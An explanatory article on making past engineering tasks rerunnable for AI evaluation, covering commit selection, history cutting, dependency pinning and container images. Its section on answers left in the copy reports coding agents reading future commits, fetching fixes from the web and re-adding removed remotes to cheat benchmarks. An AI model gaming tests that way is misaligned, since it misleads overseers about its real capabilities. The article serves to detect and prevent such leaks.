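# Making past engineering work rerunnable: restoring code, dependencies, internal tools, data and cluster services for AI evaluation

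## What a past work item needs in order to run again

AI developers test whether their models can do engineering and research work by giving them tasks that the developers' employees have already completed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the work began, and the developer checks its solution. Public coding benchmarks work similarly, but most of them draw on open-source projects whose parts anyone can download. Work inside a company depends on private libraries, private data and shared computing clusters, and these change or disappear, sometimes within weeks. To run an old task again, the developer has to restore enough of them that the task is still the same.

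A work item is a task that an engineer or researcher has completed, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or diagnosing a failing experiment.

### Why developers test models on finished work

In a test named OpenAI PRs, OpenAI had models repeat code changes that its employees had made. According to *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for one of its coding models, a key goal of this testing is to find out when a model could take over the work of OpenAI's own research engineers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities call for extra safeguards, defines a "High" level of AI self-improvement as the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. OpenAI used its test results to rule out that level for the coding model.

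OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% on 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The company places that score below its indicative threshold for High. If all bugs count equally, each bug that a model misses only because its environment lacks something lowers the score by about 2.4 percentage points. When OpenAI revised its tests for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it dropped an older set of 20 diagnosis problems, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, because a review had found some of them unsolvable under test conditions. Such faults are a safety problem because they make a capable model look weaker than it is.

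Meta's reason is more commercial, because its engineers need to choose between models and between versions of their coding assistant. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) explains the problems with the usual ways of choosing. Live experiments on users take weeks to reach statistical significance and can give those users a worse tool. Running a candidate alongside the real product without showing users its output avoids that harm, but the results vary from run to run. Public benchmarks are fast and repeatable, but their tasks differ from Meta's. SWE-bench, the best known, consists of Python issues from GitHub, while the largest share of Meta's tasks is in Hack, a language few other companies use. Public tasks also leak into models' training data, which private code is less likely to do.

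REAP turns sessions between Meta's developers and their coding assistant into tests. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the resulting 132 tasks. The best three scored within about one percentage point of each other, too close to rank, so the set can do little more than separate tiers of models. The tasks were filtered from tens of thousands of candidate code changes, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that those kept probably lean towards cleaner, better specified work.

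### What a ticket and a commit number leave out

Companies keep two obvious records of a finished task. A ticket is the written request, and a commit is a saved set of code changes with a number that identifies it. For a small open-source project, these records can supply much of what is needed to run the task again. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a repository includes a component that loads datasets. A later pull request (a code change submitted for review) adds a check so that the component no longer crashes when metadata is missing. To make a task, the benchmark's builders take the repository as it was before that change and write a request to fix the bug.

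Other work is less self-contained, as in this invented example. A training job at an AI company runs on 512 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training. The job crashes, restarts from a saved copy of the model, and then runs more slowly. An engineer receives a ticket that reads "slow since restart, please look". On the company's metrics dashboard, she sees that the accelerators now sit idle for much of the time. She compares read times from before and after the crash, works through the code of an internal storage library, and finds the cause in the data loader, the program that feeds training examples to the accelerators. The loader had first spread its reading processes across the whole 2 TB dataset, but after the restart it sent them all to the same few files, and the storage service could not keep up. She changes the loader so that each process resumes from its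 own place, and the job recovers its speed.

The ticket describes a symptom, and the commit changes a few lines in the loader. Neither preserves the dashboard readings that led the engineer to those lines, or the simultaneous reads from 512 accelerators that caused the problem.

Real requests often give as little context as this one. Jha and colleagues read all 132 of their prompts and found developers referring to internal product names, earlier changes and in-house shorthand without explaining them, though a colleague would have understood.

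Some experimental evidence suggests that restoring a commit is not always enough to continue a task. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) studied AI agents that resume half-finished work. They wrote a task whose checking program requires a database stored outside the repository, saved the machine's state partway through, and gave fresh agents the same remaining budget from three starting points. Agents that started over and agents that received only the saved code changes each solved the task in none of five attempts. Agents that received the whole machine, including the database, solved it in four of five. In the fifth, the agent had the database but overlooked a remaining step.

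This is one small experiment, in a preprint whose first author works for a company that sells such machine copies, and the two researchers built the task so that the database would decide the outcome. But they also found that on a task named extract-elf, agents that started from the saved code changes, or from a replay of the earlier commands, succeeded in all four attempts. A commit is enough when the code holds everything that matters, which is plainly not true of the data-loader job.

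Large companies face a further obstacle, which Jha and colleagues call the "time travel" problem. An evaluator at Meta can retrieve an old commit and still be unable to build it or search it as its author did. Meta keeps most of its code in a monorepo, one very large repository, which its engineers search and navigate with remote services. Those services continuously index the latest code and cannot go back to match an old commit. Command-line tools and compilers expire automatically, typically after 30 to 365 days. Build systems rely on precomputed indices of the whole repository that expire within days to weeks, and current tools may fail to regenerate them for older code.

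*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a sensible list of what to keep instead: the state of the repository when the task began, the instruction as the assistant received it, the context and tools it could use, and the evidence on which the organisation accepted the result. Saving these four things as the work happens makes it much easier to rerun later. However, a list of permitted tools does not preserve what the tools returned at the time. The engineer's record would show that she had a dashboard, but its readings would need to be saved separately.

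### Definitions

A snapshot is a stored copy of some part of the environment at a given moment. It may cover as little as one repository or as much as a whole machine with its running programs, so the term is only informative if one knows what the copy covers. The pre-change state is the code just before the original fix or feature went in. The reference solution is the change the engineers made, which is one of several acceptable answers. In the example, the engineer could also have fixed the slowdown by having the loader shuffle its files again after each restart.

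*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) packages each of its 80 coding tasks as a directory with a written instruction, a container image holding a snapshot of the repository, hidden tests and a reference solution for diagnostic use. A container image is a packaged file system with software installed, from which identical isolated machines can start. Only 34 of the tasks start from a real past commit; Tencent's team wrote the rest from scratch.

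A fail-to-pass test fails on the pre-change state and passes once the task is solved. But a test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a machine running out of memory or not starting properly. In an early version of REAP, Jha and colleagues ran each candidate test once on the old code and kept those that failed. Some had failed for such reasons and later passed even when the model had changed nothing, which inflated the scores.

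Many work items have no fail-to-pass test. Diagnosing a fault, for example, produces an explanation that a grader has to judge. In one analysis of its debugging test for GPT-5.5, OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause.

Fidelity is how closely the restored environment behaves like the original. A crude stand-in can have high fidelity for one task and very low fidelity for another. A spreadsheet of old readings replaces the dashboard well enough for an engineer who needs three known charts, but badly for one who does not yet know which chart to open. Fidelity is often lost through drift, which is unintended change over time in something that was meant to stay the same. In a different kind of test, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer the final turn of past user conversations, and listed among the method's limits both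 drift in its traffic and its own processing systems and the difficulty of faithfully reconstructing the contexts and environments of real use.

### Seven layers under a work item

*Change2Task* (2026) lists what a past code change needs before anyone can run it as a test: dependencies, services, build commands, a way to find the tests, and isolation from other programs. That list is enough for a bug fix with a test suite. An engineer who investigates a live training job needs more, and her needs can be sorted into seven layers: source code, external packages and toolchain, internal libraries and tools, data and run artifacts, cluster services and hardware, permissions, and the clock.

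Source code includes configuration files, build scripts, and any edits the engineer made on her own machine but never committed. Jha and colleagues do not yet restore these uncommitted edits but plan to. External packages come from outside the company, and the toolchain consists of the compilers, build system and other programs that turn source code into something that runs. Internal libraries and tools do the same jobs, but outsiders do not keep old copies of them, so any version the company deletes is lost.

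Run artifacts are what an experiment leaves behind, such as logs, metrics and saved model weights. They are often the only evidence of what went wrong, but companies keep some of them only briefly, as Meta does with the logs of its automatic tests. Cluster services are programs that many users share, such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines and the storage service that slowed down in the example.

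Rerunning a work item requires the permissions the engineer had, which are easy to forget because nobody notices permissions that work. A test account usually can't read the storage service's logs or restart the training job, both of which the engineer could do. Company rules can also prevent a rerun. Jha and colleagues mention deployment policies that may forbid running outdated code against services close to production.

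The clock matters because a lot of software depends on the current time. Access keys expire, and a dashboard that shows the last 24 hours will show an empty chart when a model opens it a year later, even if somebody has preserved all the old readings.

### Stored, rebuilt, replaced or left out

An evaluator has four options for each layer. The first is to store it exactly, which generally means that somebody saved a copy at the time. The second is to rebuild it from a description, for instance by installing packages from a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. *Change2Task* points to Repo2Run, a tool that automatically writes the installation recipe for a container image and corrects it from feedback. A rebuilt layer may match the original perfectly or differ in ways that nobody notices until a test behaves oddly.

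An engineer can replace a layer that cannot be restored with a substitute, as Meta does on a large scale. Meta cannot bring back the old monorepo with its tools, so it takes the current code and reverses the one change that solved the task, a technique known as backing out. The model then works with the current versions of the search service, the compilers and everything else.

She can also leave the layer out. If the layer was essential, the task becomes impossible, and careful builders then discard the whole work item. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to real repositories, rejects a candidate when its environment cannot be made reproducible or when the task requires private services. This rule is reasonable for a public benchmark, but inside an AI company it would exclude much of the work the tests are meant to measure, because research engineers use private services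 all day.

The table applies the four outcomes to the invented data-loader task. The outcomes are also invented, but an evaluator with a limited budget might well choose each of them.

| Layer | What the engineer used | What the evaluator does | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The repository, plus one configuration file she had edited and not committed | Stores the repository exactly; leaves out the edited file | The model sees a default setting that the slow job did not use |
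| External packages and toolchain | Python packages, a compiler, accelerator drivers | Rebuilds them from a lockfile and an installation recipe | Probably none, unless a driver version affects speed |
| Internal libraries and tools | The storage library and the metrics dashboard | Replaces the library with its current release and the dashboard with a file of exported readings | The new release may handle crowded reads better and hide the fault; the export contains only the charts that somebody chose |
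| Data and run artifacts | The 2 TB dataset, the job's logs, the saved model from which it restarted | Replaces the dataset with a 20 GB sample; stores the logs and the saved model exactly | The sample fits in memory, so reads are never slow |
| Cluster services and hardware | 512 accelerators, the scheduler, the shared storage service | Replaces them with one machine that has 8 accelerators and a local disk | Too few processes read at once to overload anything |
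| Permissions | The right to read storage logs and restart the job | Leaves them out | The model cannot try its repair on the real job |
| Clock | Readings from the hours around the restart | Leaves it out, so the machine reports today's date | Queries for recent readings return nothing |

Under these choices the model could still find the fault by reading the loader's code and the old logs, but it could not observe the slowdown or confirm that its repair works. The exported charts, by contrast, make the task easier. Whoever exported them already knew the answer and probably picked the readings that reveal it, so the model can skip the search that took up much of the engineer's time.

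The layers also depend on one another. If the developer provides all 512 accelerators but keeps the 20 GB sample, each machine holds the whole sample in memory, the storage service is barely used, and the training job runs at full speed with the bug still in it.

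## Restoring the source code without revealing the later fix

Companies preserve source code better than any of the other six layers. Git, the version control system that most software projects use, keeps every state of a project that engineers have saved, and an evaluator can return to any of them with one command. She still has to pick the right state and restore the files that Git does not hold. She also has to remove whatever people added later, because an ordinary copy of the repository includes the later fix.

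### Choosing the starting commit

Engineers usually change a company's code on a branch, a separate line of commits that they merge into the main line once colleagues have approved the work. The pre-change state could then be either the fork point, which is the commit where the branch left the main line, or the parent of the merge, which is the main line just before the change arrived. In a busy repository, hundreds of other people's changes can lie between the two.

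Those changes can alter the task. Suppose the engineer with the slow data loader starts her branch on Tuesday and merges it on Friday. On Wednesday a colleague adds a warning to the main branch that appears whenever too many processes read one file. A model that starts from the parent of the merge can find the cause of the slowdown by running the job and reading the warning, whereas a model that starts from the fork point has to work it out without the warning, as she did.

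The fork point is usually the better choice for that reason, but it can break the tests. Hidden tests often come from the merged version of the code, and if they call a function that someone added to the main line after the fork, they fail at the fork point whatever the model does. An evaluator can catch this by applying the reference solution to the chosen commit and running the tests. The reference solution has to match that commit. It consists of the changes on the branch if the evaluator chose the fork point, or the changes that the merge made to the main line if the evaluator chose the parent of the merge. If the evaluator mixes these up, the changes may not even apply.

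The fork point, where the engineer's branch left the main line, is easier to find if the change reached the main line through an ordinary merge commit. Such a commit has two parents, and the command `git merge-base` finds their latest common ancestor. That ancestor is the fork point unless the engineer merged newer main-line code into the branch partway through the work. In that case, the command returns the last main-line commit she merged, and the evaluator has to follow the branch's own commits further back. Many companies instead squash a branch into a single commit, and the fork point then survives only if the code-hosting service kept the branch.

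Other teams rebase, which means that Git replays the branch's commits one by one on top of the main line. The evaluator then needs the parent of the first commit in the series, because the parent of the last commit already contains most of the fix.

A diagnosis may involve no merge. The slow training job ran the code it was launched with, possibly weeks before the engineer created her branch, so a model asked to find the fault needs the launched commit. A model asked to repair it needs the commit where her branch forked. Meta's method avoids this choice by backing out the change from today's code, but the model can then read everything written since, including comments and tests that refer to the fix.

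### Files that Git stores elsewhere

Checking out a commit returns the project's files to their earlier contents, but some of those files only point to content stored elsewhere. A submodule is a second repository nested inside the first, and the outer repository records only its address and the exact commit to use. Git can fetch that commit if the second repository still exists at the same address and still contains the commit. If the commit is missing, using the submodule's newest version instead can introduce the later fix.

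Large files, such as saved model weights, are often stored on a separate server through an extension named Git LFS. The repository holds only a pointer, a three-line text file with the large file's size and a hash, which is a short code computed from its contents. If the server has since deleted the large file, the checkout may contain only the pointer. A program that loads the weights then reports that they are corrupt, and the model being evaluated spends time on a fault unrelated to the task. The evaluator can find these pointers by searching the checkout before giving it to any model.

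Many projects also generate part of their code during the build, such as the functions one service uses to call another. Engineers often leave these files out of Git because the build can recreate them. Files left over from a later build can contain function names that exist only because of the fix. After a checkout, the evaluator therefore has to delete any existing generated files and regenerate them from the old definitions, ideally with the old version of the generator.

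### Edits, flags and settings outside the repository

Uncommitted edits, such as the engineer's configuration file, are the hardest part to recover, because Git never stored them. They are most likely to be recoverable if another tool recorded them at the time. Some experiment-tracking programs save uncommitted changes with each run, and a coding assistant may keep a log of every file it altered. Without such a record, the engineer might be able to reconstruct the edit from memory within a week or two, but after a year the evaluator can only guess.

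Feature flags can make a bug disappear even when the source code is restored exactly. A flag is a switch, usually held in a separate configuration service, that turns a piece of code on or off without changing the code itself. Suppose the loader's faulty restart behaviour ran only for jobs with a certain flag on. After the repair, the company makes the new behaviour permanent and deletes the flag. When the restored code looks up the deleted flag, it gets the default value "off" and never runs the faulty part.

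The evaluator needs the flag values from the time of the task, which she can take from the configuration service's change log if the company keeps one long enough. She writes them to a file and has the restored code read that file instead of the live service. This also avoids revealing the repair, because the live service may list a newer flag whose name describes it. Job templates and environment variables need similar treatment. Sometimes the engineer's whole repair was a change to one of these settings, in which case the repository contains no reference solution.

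### OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI's internal tests are the best-documented case of an AI company restoring its own code to evaluate AI. For each task in OpenAI PRs, OpenAI checks out a "pre-PR branch" of the repository. An agent receives a prompt describing the required changes and edits the code with command-line tools and Python. The attempt succeeds only if it passes all the hidden unit tests specific to the task. People write the prompts, the tests and any hints.

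Human authors solve two problems with raw company records. The person who writes a pull request's description already knows the solution and may give it away, and the pull request's tests may accept only the solution that the engineer happened to choose. SWE-bench relies more directly on existing records. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, the model receives the code before the fix and the text of the original issue, and the fail-to-pass tests come from the engineers' own change. SWE-bench also reruns some older tests to check that the model has broken nothing else, a condition that OpenAI's account of its own grading does not include. The drawback of writing prompts by hand is that the author decides how much of the engineer's search the model can skip.

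OpenAI does not say whether "pre-PR branch" means the fork point or the parent of the merge, or whether it strips later history from the copy. Both choices affect how hard the tasks are.

The scores rose over 2025. In the safety document for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. It suspected that an earlier model, o3-mini, scored lower because of poor instruction following and confusion about the format for calling tools. OpenAI had also fixed incorrect grading on a minority of the tasks. It did not rerun older models, but estimated that the fix might raise their scores by one to five percentage points. Grading errors can therefore change a score by as much as the gap between o3 and o4-mini.

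Later results appear in charts, and the text gives only their ranking. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had set a new high in November 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking then beat it, and GPT-5.2-Codex matched GPT-5.2 Thinking in December.

By the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, Monorepo-Bench had replaced OpenAI PRs. OpenAI does not present it as a successor, but describes the procedure in almost the same words, with tasks taken from one large internal repository. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared them with. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the benchmark had been "becoming saturated", meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models, and left it out of the tests for GPT-6 Astra.

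Scores can saturate because models solve nearly every task, or because they solve every solvable task and the rest are faulty. OpenAI's review of its diagnosis problems found some that were unsolvable, so it is worth checking for faulty tasks whenever scores level off. The tests that replaced Monorepo-Bench include the 41 research bugs and a task on writing low-level code for OpenAI's own chips, but none replays employees' pull requests.

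### Answers left in the copy

A repository checked out at an old commit can still contain the later fix. The checkout restores the old files, but the later commits remain in the hidden folder that holds Git's database. By default, `git log` lists only the current commit and its ancestors, so the fix doesn't appear. With the `--all` option, it also lists commits on every other branch and tag, including the one that fixed the bug.

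In 2025, people who examined agents' work on SWE-bench found that the agents had read future commits in this way. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to hide later history and believed it was sufficient. They called the failure an ordinary bug and patched it. They thought it had gone unnoticed for so long because only recent models seemed to exploit it, possibly as a result of their training.

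The maintainers' account does not include a rate, but a later audit gives some idea of scale. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, run at its maximum setting, extracted the future fix from the bundled history in 9% of recorded runs. In 57%, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost verbatim. Cursor also develops its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how rivals' scores look. The percentages also do not directly measure how much scores were inflated, since the model might have solved some of those tasks unaided.

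The previous year, by contrast, when OpenAI ran o3 with web access on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, its staff read the runs and found that the models did not search for solutions to specific tasks. The two companies examined different models on different benchmarks, so part of the difference may have causes other than the models' strength. But an environment that was safe for the models of early 2025 may leak badly with stronger ones. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, detected so much cheating by that model that it did not consider its own measurement robust.

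Agents may look for the fix elsewhere after it has been removed from the local repository. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a task from Django, a Python web framework, on which the company had already cleaned the local repository. The agent tried to download a fresh copy of Django from GitHub and search its history for commits that mentioned the relevant part of the code, but the attempt failed with an error. The training environments for Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight coding model, had their remotes (the stored addresses of other copies), branches and tags removed. Later in training, agents began to add the remote address again or to fetch the history with other download tools.

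For a private repository, the public web is much less likely to reveal the later fix. A model could still find it through the company's own code-hosting site or a live search tool that indexes today's code, and blocking the public internet does not close either route. OpenAI ran OpenAI PRs without web browsing for a different reason: it feared that its internal code could leak out.

Files outside Git can also reveal the fix. Cursor describes a task built on a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing structured data. The container image dated from after the fix and included jq, so when the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy, the result hinted that somebody had already fixed it. Inside a company, an installed package built from a later version of the same repository gives the same hint, and it may also contain the corrected source code. Compiled files, test caches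 and editors' search indices can contain the later code too.

### Cutting the history

Git makes it possible to remove a later fix while keeping the earlier history, because each commit records its parents but not its children. Anyone who starts from an old commit can trace the history back to the project's beginning but not forward to the fix. Later commits are reachable only through other references, such as a branch, a tag or the reflog, which is Git's local record of where each branch has pointed. Deleting these references is not enough, because the commits stay in the database until Git removes them. By default, Git keeps recent ones for two weeks, and an agent can find them by listing the whole database.

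Superconductor, which runs coding agents on benchmark tasks, adopted a full clean-up after agents had used GitHub's command-line program to look for the original pull request. The company attributes 12 such runs to ten Grok 4.5 agents and two Composer 2.5 agents. Before an agent starts, the clean-up now:

1. keeps the current branch and the history reachable from its starting commit;
2. removes every remote and every other branch, tag or similar name;
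3. deletes the temporary pointers that Git leaves after operations such as a download;
4. expires every entry in the reflog;
5. removes every object that nothing points to any longer.

Superconductor also restricts the agents' direct web access. Agents can still compare versions, commit their own work and read the history from before the starting point.

An evaluator can reach the same result by creating an empty repository and pushing only the starting commit into it, since Git then sends that commit, its ancestors and their files. This is safer because she does not need to remember every place where a later commit could remain. Cloning the original repository from a folder on the same machine is not enough, because Git normally copies the whole database, including later commits. Each submodule has its own database, so she needs to repeat the process for each one.

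Some builders go further and supply the files with no history at all. This is the safest option, but it also takes away the most information. Engineers use history to find out who wrote a line, what problem it solved and which change introduced a fault. In the data-loader case, a commit message from three months earlier might explain why the restart code assigns files as it does. Without that message, the model has to infer the reason from the code, so its task is harder than the engineer's. The loss matters most in tasks where something used to work, because one standard method, `git bisect`, finds the change that broke it by testing older commits.

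Even the moderate cut can give software a wrong version number or stop it from building if it removes all tags, because some projects compute their version from the nearest tag. Keeping the tags that point to ancestors of the starting commit solves this. The cut also removes colleagues' unmerged branches, which the engineer could have read at the time. An evaluator could keep the branches that existed then, but commit dates don't reliably show what was visible, because an engineer can write a commit on Monday and share it on Friday. Unless the code-hosting service logged when each branch arrived, it is better to remove them.

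Commits made before the final fix can also reveal it. Teams sometimes merge a fix, find that it causes problems, revert it and later merge a corrected version. If the evaluator starts from the parent of the second merge, the repository history still contains the first version of the fix. She should look for earlier attempts and start before the first one, or treat the item as a different task in which the model, like the engineers at that point, has access to the record of a failed fix.

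### Testing the cut

A clean `git log --all` is weak evidence that the later fix is gone, because the command lists only commits reachable from a branch, tag or other ref. A stronger test is to compare the output of two commands. `git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check` lists every object in the database, and `git rev-list --objects <starting-commit>` lists every object that the starting commit or its ancestors need. In a freshly cut repository, both should list the same objects, and any object that appears only in the first list needs an explanation.

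The evaluator can also search for the answer. Git names each stored file by a hash of its contents, so she can hash the files in the reference solution and check whether the repository's object database contains them. A match means that an exact copy of a corrected file is present, but this is not a leak if the fix only restored an older version of the file. Outside Git, she can search the whole machine, including installed packages and caches, for a function name or error message that first appeared in the fix. These searches miss paraphrases, such as a design note that explains the planned repair.

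Whoever builds the environment should test network access separately, from inside the environment and with the agent's permissions, by trying to reach the public repository, the internal code host and the code-search service. Each attempt should fail unless the task needs that service.

Finally, she can give a capable model the finished environment and ask it to find the original fix by any means other than solving the task. If the model finds it, the environment has a leak. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that there is no leak, since a later model may search better. Somebody should therefore also read a sample of the real runs each time a new model is tested, starting with successful runs that finish unusually quickly or whose changes match the reference solution down to the variable names.

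## Rebuilding external packages, compilers and system libraries

A repository restored at the right commit may still not run, because most of the code a project executes comes from outside the repository. A Python project of a few thousand lines can depend on a hundred external packages, an interpreter, a C compiler and dozens of operating system libraries. Git usually stores, at most, files that name these dependencies, and the same name can refer to different software a year later.

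### Why an old commit stops building

Most projects specify a range of acceptable versions for each package they need. In a Python project, the line `numpy>=1.20` allows version 1.20 or later of NumPy, a numerical library. The package manager, which downloads and installs packages, normally picks the newest version it can find. In June 2024 the newest version became NumPy 2.0, which did not work with compiled modules built against NumPy 1. A fresh installation of an unchanged commit could therefore succeed in May and fail in July. Fixing the exact versions of the direct dependencies solves only part of the problem, because those packages have their own dependencies, most of which are also requested by range.

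Packages also disappear. *There and Back Again*, by Tufano, Palomba and colleagues, describes 193 commits of Apache Oltu, a Java project, that failed to compile because the build could not download a library for secure authorisation. The researchers could not tell whether the address in the build file had been wrong from the start or had stopped working later. This matters to an evaluator because in the first case the original engineer had a broken build too. Inside a company, old test logs can show which happened, if anyone kept them.

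Container images change in a similar way. An image recipe normally starts from a base image that somebody else publishes, often named by a tag such as `python:3.11-slim`. The maintainers point the tag at a new image whenever they rebuild, so the same recipe can start from different system libraries a few months later.

Compilers become stricter. GCC 14, a release of the most widely used C compiler on Linux, rejects calls to undeclared functions, which earlier releases accepted with a warning. Java long had a reputation for running old programs without trouble, but *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions (Registered Report)* (2024), a plan for a study of 2,500 projects, lists two releases that broke compatibility. Java 9 divided the platform into modules, among other breaking changes, and Java 17 stopped programs from accessing its internals.

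Even a successful build can spoil the task if it installs different package versions. Suppose the slow data loader from the earlier example relied on an external package to divide files among its reading processes, and a later release shuffles the files by default. The restored job then runs at full speed, and the model has no problem to find. A newer release can also make the task impossible, for example by rewording an error message whose text a hidden test checks. Every model then fails, however good its repair is.

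### How many old commits still build

In September 2014, Tufano and colleagues copied 100 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation and tried to compile all 219,395 commits on their main branches. They used a single version of Maven, a tool that downloads a project's packages and compiles its code. On average, 38% of a project's commits compiled, and the median was about 30%. In 58% of the failures, Maven could not obtain something the project depended on, while errors in the source code accounted for only 4%.

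A careful evaluator could do better than 38%. No commit compiled in 18 of the projects, because these were parts of larger projects and the researchers built them without the parent. The other 82 average about 46%. The researchers also automated every build, whereas someone who needs one particular commit can try several versions of Java and search for a missing package by hand. But the researchers only compiled the code. A work item also needs its tests to run, and tests often need further packages, services and data.

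Older commits compiled less often, though the gap is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. In the median project, 12% of the oldest quarter of commits compiled, against 47% of the newest quarter, so the researchers describe recent commits as 3.76 times more likely to compile. The averages across projects are much closer, at 36% and 44%. Some projects rarely compiled at any age, and others rarely failed. Apache Qpid Proton, which depended on only two external libraries, compiled at all 1,759 commits. Apache Oozie had 408 broken commits in a row after a developer updated one logging package to a version that Maven could not find.

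Other studies of Java report build success rates from under 15% to 82%, largely because they chose different commits. The low figure comes from *Compilation of Commit Changes within Java Source Code Repositories* (2024), which ran the projects' own build scripts on fixes for known security vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2005. The high figure comes from *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026), which studied 25 projects after discarding any whose five latest commits all failed to build. It also left out 9,943 very old commits that needed outdated versions of Java or Maven.

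Even current code often fails to build on a machine its developers did not set up. *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability* (2017) reports that more than 38% of over 7,000 Java projects on GitHub did not build, mostly because of dependency problems.

An AI company's work items are usually only months old and come from maintained code, so they should build at a rate towards the upper end of this range. But the company's code is mostly Python and C++, and research projects tend to depend on packages that change quickly and have compiled parts, so the Java rates are probably a poor guide to how often these projects build.

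### Fixing the versions

A lockfile is the easiest remedy if the engineers committed one. It records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages brought in, and usually a hash of each file. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, an author can "yank" a release, after which package managers skip it unless a project requests that exact version. Installing from a lockfile still works in this case because it specifies the exact version. If the author deletes the release altogether, the lockfile lists a file that no longer exists.

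Many libraries have no lockfile, because their developers want them to work alongside whatever else a user has installed. Most lockfiles do not cover the compiler or the system libraries, and many omit packages needed only to build other packages. This omission broke many installations in July 2023, when Cython 3.0 came out. Cython translates Python-like code into C, and the build instructions of PyYAML, a popular package for reading configuration files, listed Cython as a requirement without giving a version. Anyone who had pinned PyYAML to version 5.4.1 and installed it from source now got the new Cython, and the build crashed.

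If there is no lockfile, the evaluator can set the package manager to ignore releases published after a certain date. The JavaScript package manager npm has the `--before` option for this, and uv, a package manager for Python, has `--exclude-newer`. For tools without such an option, she can put a small server that hides later releases between the package manager and the public index. Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions that many images build on, keep dated copies of their archives, so she can install system libraries as of that date too.

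The commit date is the obvious cut-off for package versions, but it only gives an estimate of what the engineer had installed. It selects the newest versions available that day, which a new colleague would have received. The engineer may have installed her packages months earlier and never upgraded them. Training jobs often print the versions of their main packages when they start, so an old log can correct the estimate. Keeping the cut-off in place while the model works also prevents a leak, because the model cannot install a later release that contains the fix.

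Both remedies work only with files that still exist. Many companies route downloads through a mirror, a company server that keeps a copy of each package an employee installs. The evaluator can get the original files from the mirror even after their author has deleted them from the public index. But administrators clear files from mirrors to save space, and a rule that deletes packages nobody has downloaded for six months will remove the ones that only old commits need. The evaluator therefore has to copy the packages for her chosen work items before they are deleted. Internal packages are often stored on the same server under the same rule.

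Most of this rebuilding is unnecessary if the original job's container image still exists. Every image has a digest, a hash of its contents that always identifies the same image, whereas a tag can be reassigned. Company clusters commonly run jobs in containers, and their records may include the digest of each job's image. If the registry, the server that stores images, still has that image, the evaluator can run a container with the same packages, compiler and system libraries that the engineer's job had. She should then copy the image to storage where nobody deletes old ones.

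Functional package managers such as Nix treat a build as a function of its inputs: the source code, compiler, libraries and build options. Nix stores each result under a name that includes a hash of those inputs, so copies of a library built with different compilers can coexist. A project can fix one revision of the whole Nix package collection, which also fixes the compiler and the C library. Years later, that revision still gives the same build instructions, but Nix needs the original source files or a stored copy of the results.

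Most projects do not use Nix. To convert an old project, an evaluator has to match each package to the version the engineer had, which is difficult because the Nix package collection often contains only one version of a package at a time. For a project that did not originally use Nix, a stored image is closer to the original.

### Keeping the image or keeping its recipe

A container image is normally built from a Dockerfile, a text file that lists the installation steps in order. Benchmark builders sometimes store only the Dockerfile because it is small and easy to read. But rebuilding from it later can produce different files from those saved in the original image.

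*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of success in rebuilding an image, from strictest to loosest: the new image is bit-for-bit identical to the old one, it is functionally equivalent (it contains the same software components at the same versions), or the build merely finishes. The paper adds that reproducing software bug for bug requires exactly the same versions. An evaluator whose task is built around a bug therefore needs them too.

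*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) measured how often Dockerfiles build and how often rebuilding them gives an identical image. The study took 2,000 GitHub repositories whose maintainers had edited a Dockerfile in 2024 and tried to build one image from each. Of these, 1,123 (56.1%) produced an image. The study then built each working Dockerfile twice on the same platform, and 30 (2.7%) gave identical images. Setting all timestamps to a fixed value made another 209 identical, and 884 still differed.

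For an evaluator, the 2.7% is too pessimistic in one respect, because many of the differences could not affect a task. Of the images that Solarin inspected after fixing the timestamps, 43% differed in system logs and 37% in caches. Even the official image for the programming language Go, rebuilt from its own Dockerfile, differed from the published one in two of its five layers, and only in details such as file times. The 2.7% is too optimistic in another respect, because Solarin ran the two builds under the same conditions and close together, so package authors had little time to publish anything new. His experiment mostly measures noise within the build process, and an evaluator who rebuilds an image after a year must also deal with a year of new releases.

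The gap appears in one of his own examples, where he changes a Dockerfile whose builds differ into one whose builds are identical. He does this by naming the base image by its digest, fixing the timestamps and requesting version 3.0.0 of Flask, a package for building websites. Flask depends on several other packages whose versions the Dockerfile does not fix. Two builds made today match, but a build made after the next release of one of those packages will differ.

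Malka and colleagues point out that images are large, need deliberate archiving, are typically tied to one type of processor, and are hard to inspect or modify. Evaluators do need to modify them, for instance to add the program through which the model issues commands. They can do this by adding a layer on top of the old image, without repeating the old steps. If they rerun the whole Dockerfile instead, they may replace many of the packages without noticing. It is best to store both, run the image, and use the Dockerfile as documentation.

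### Programs that rebuild environments automatically

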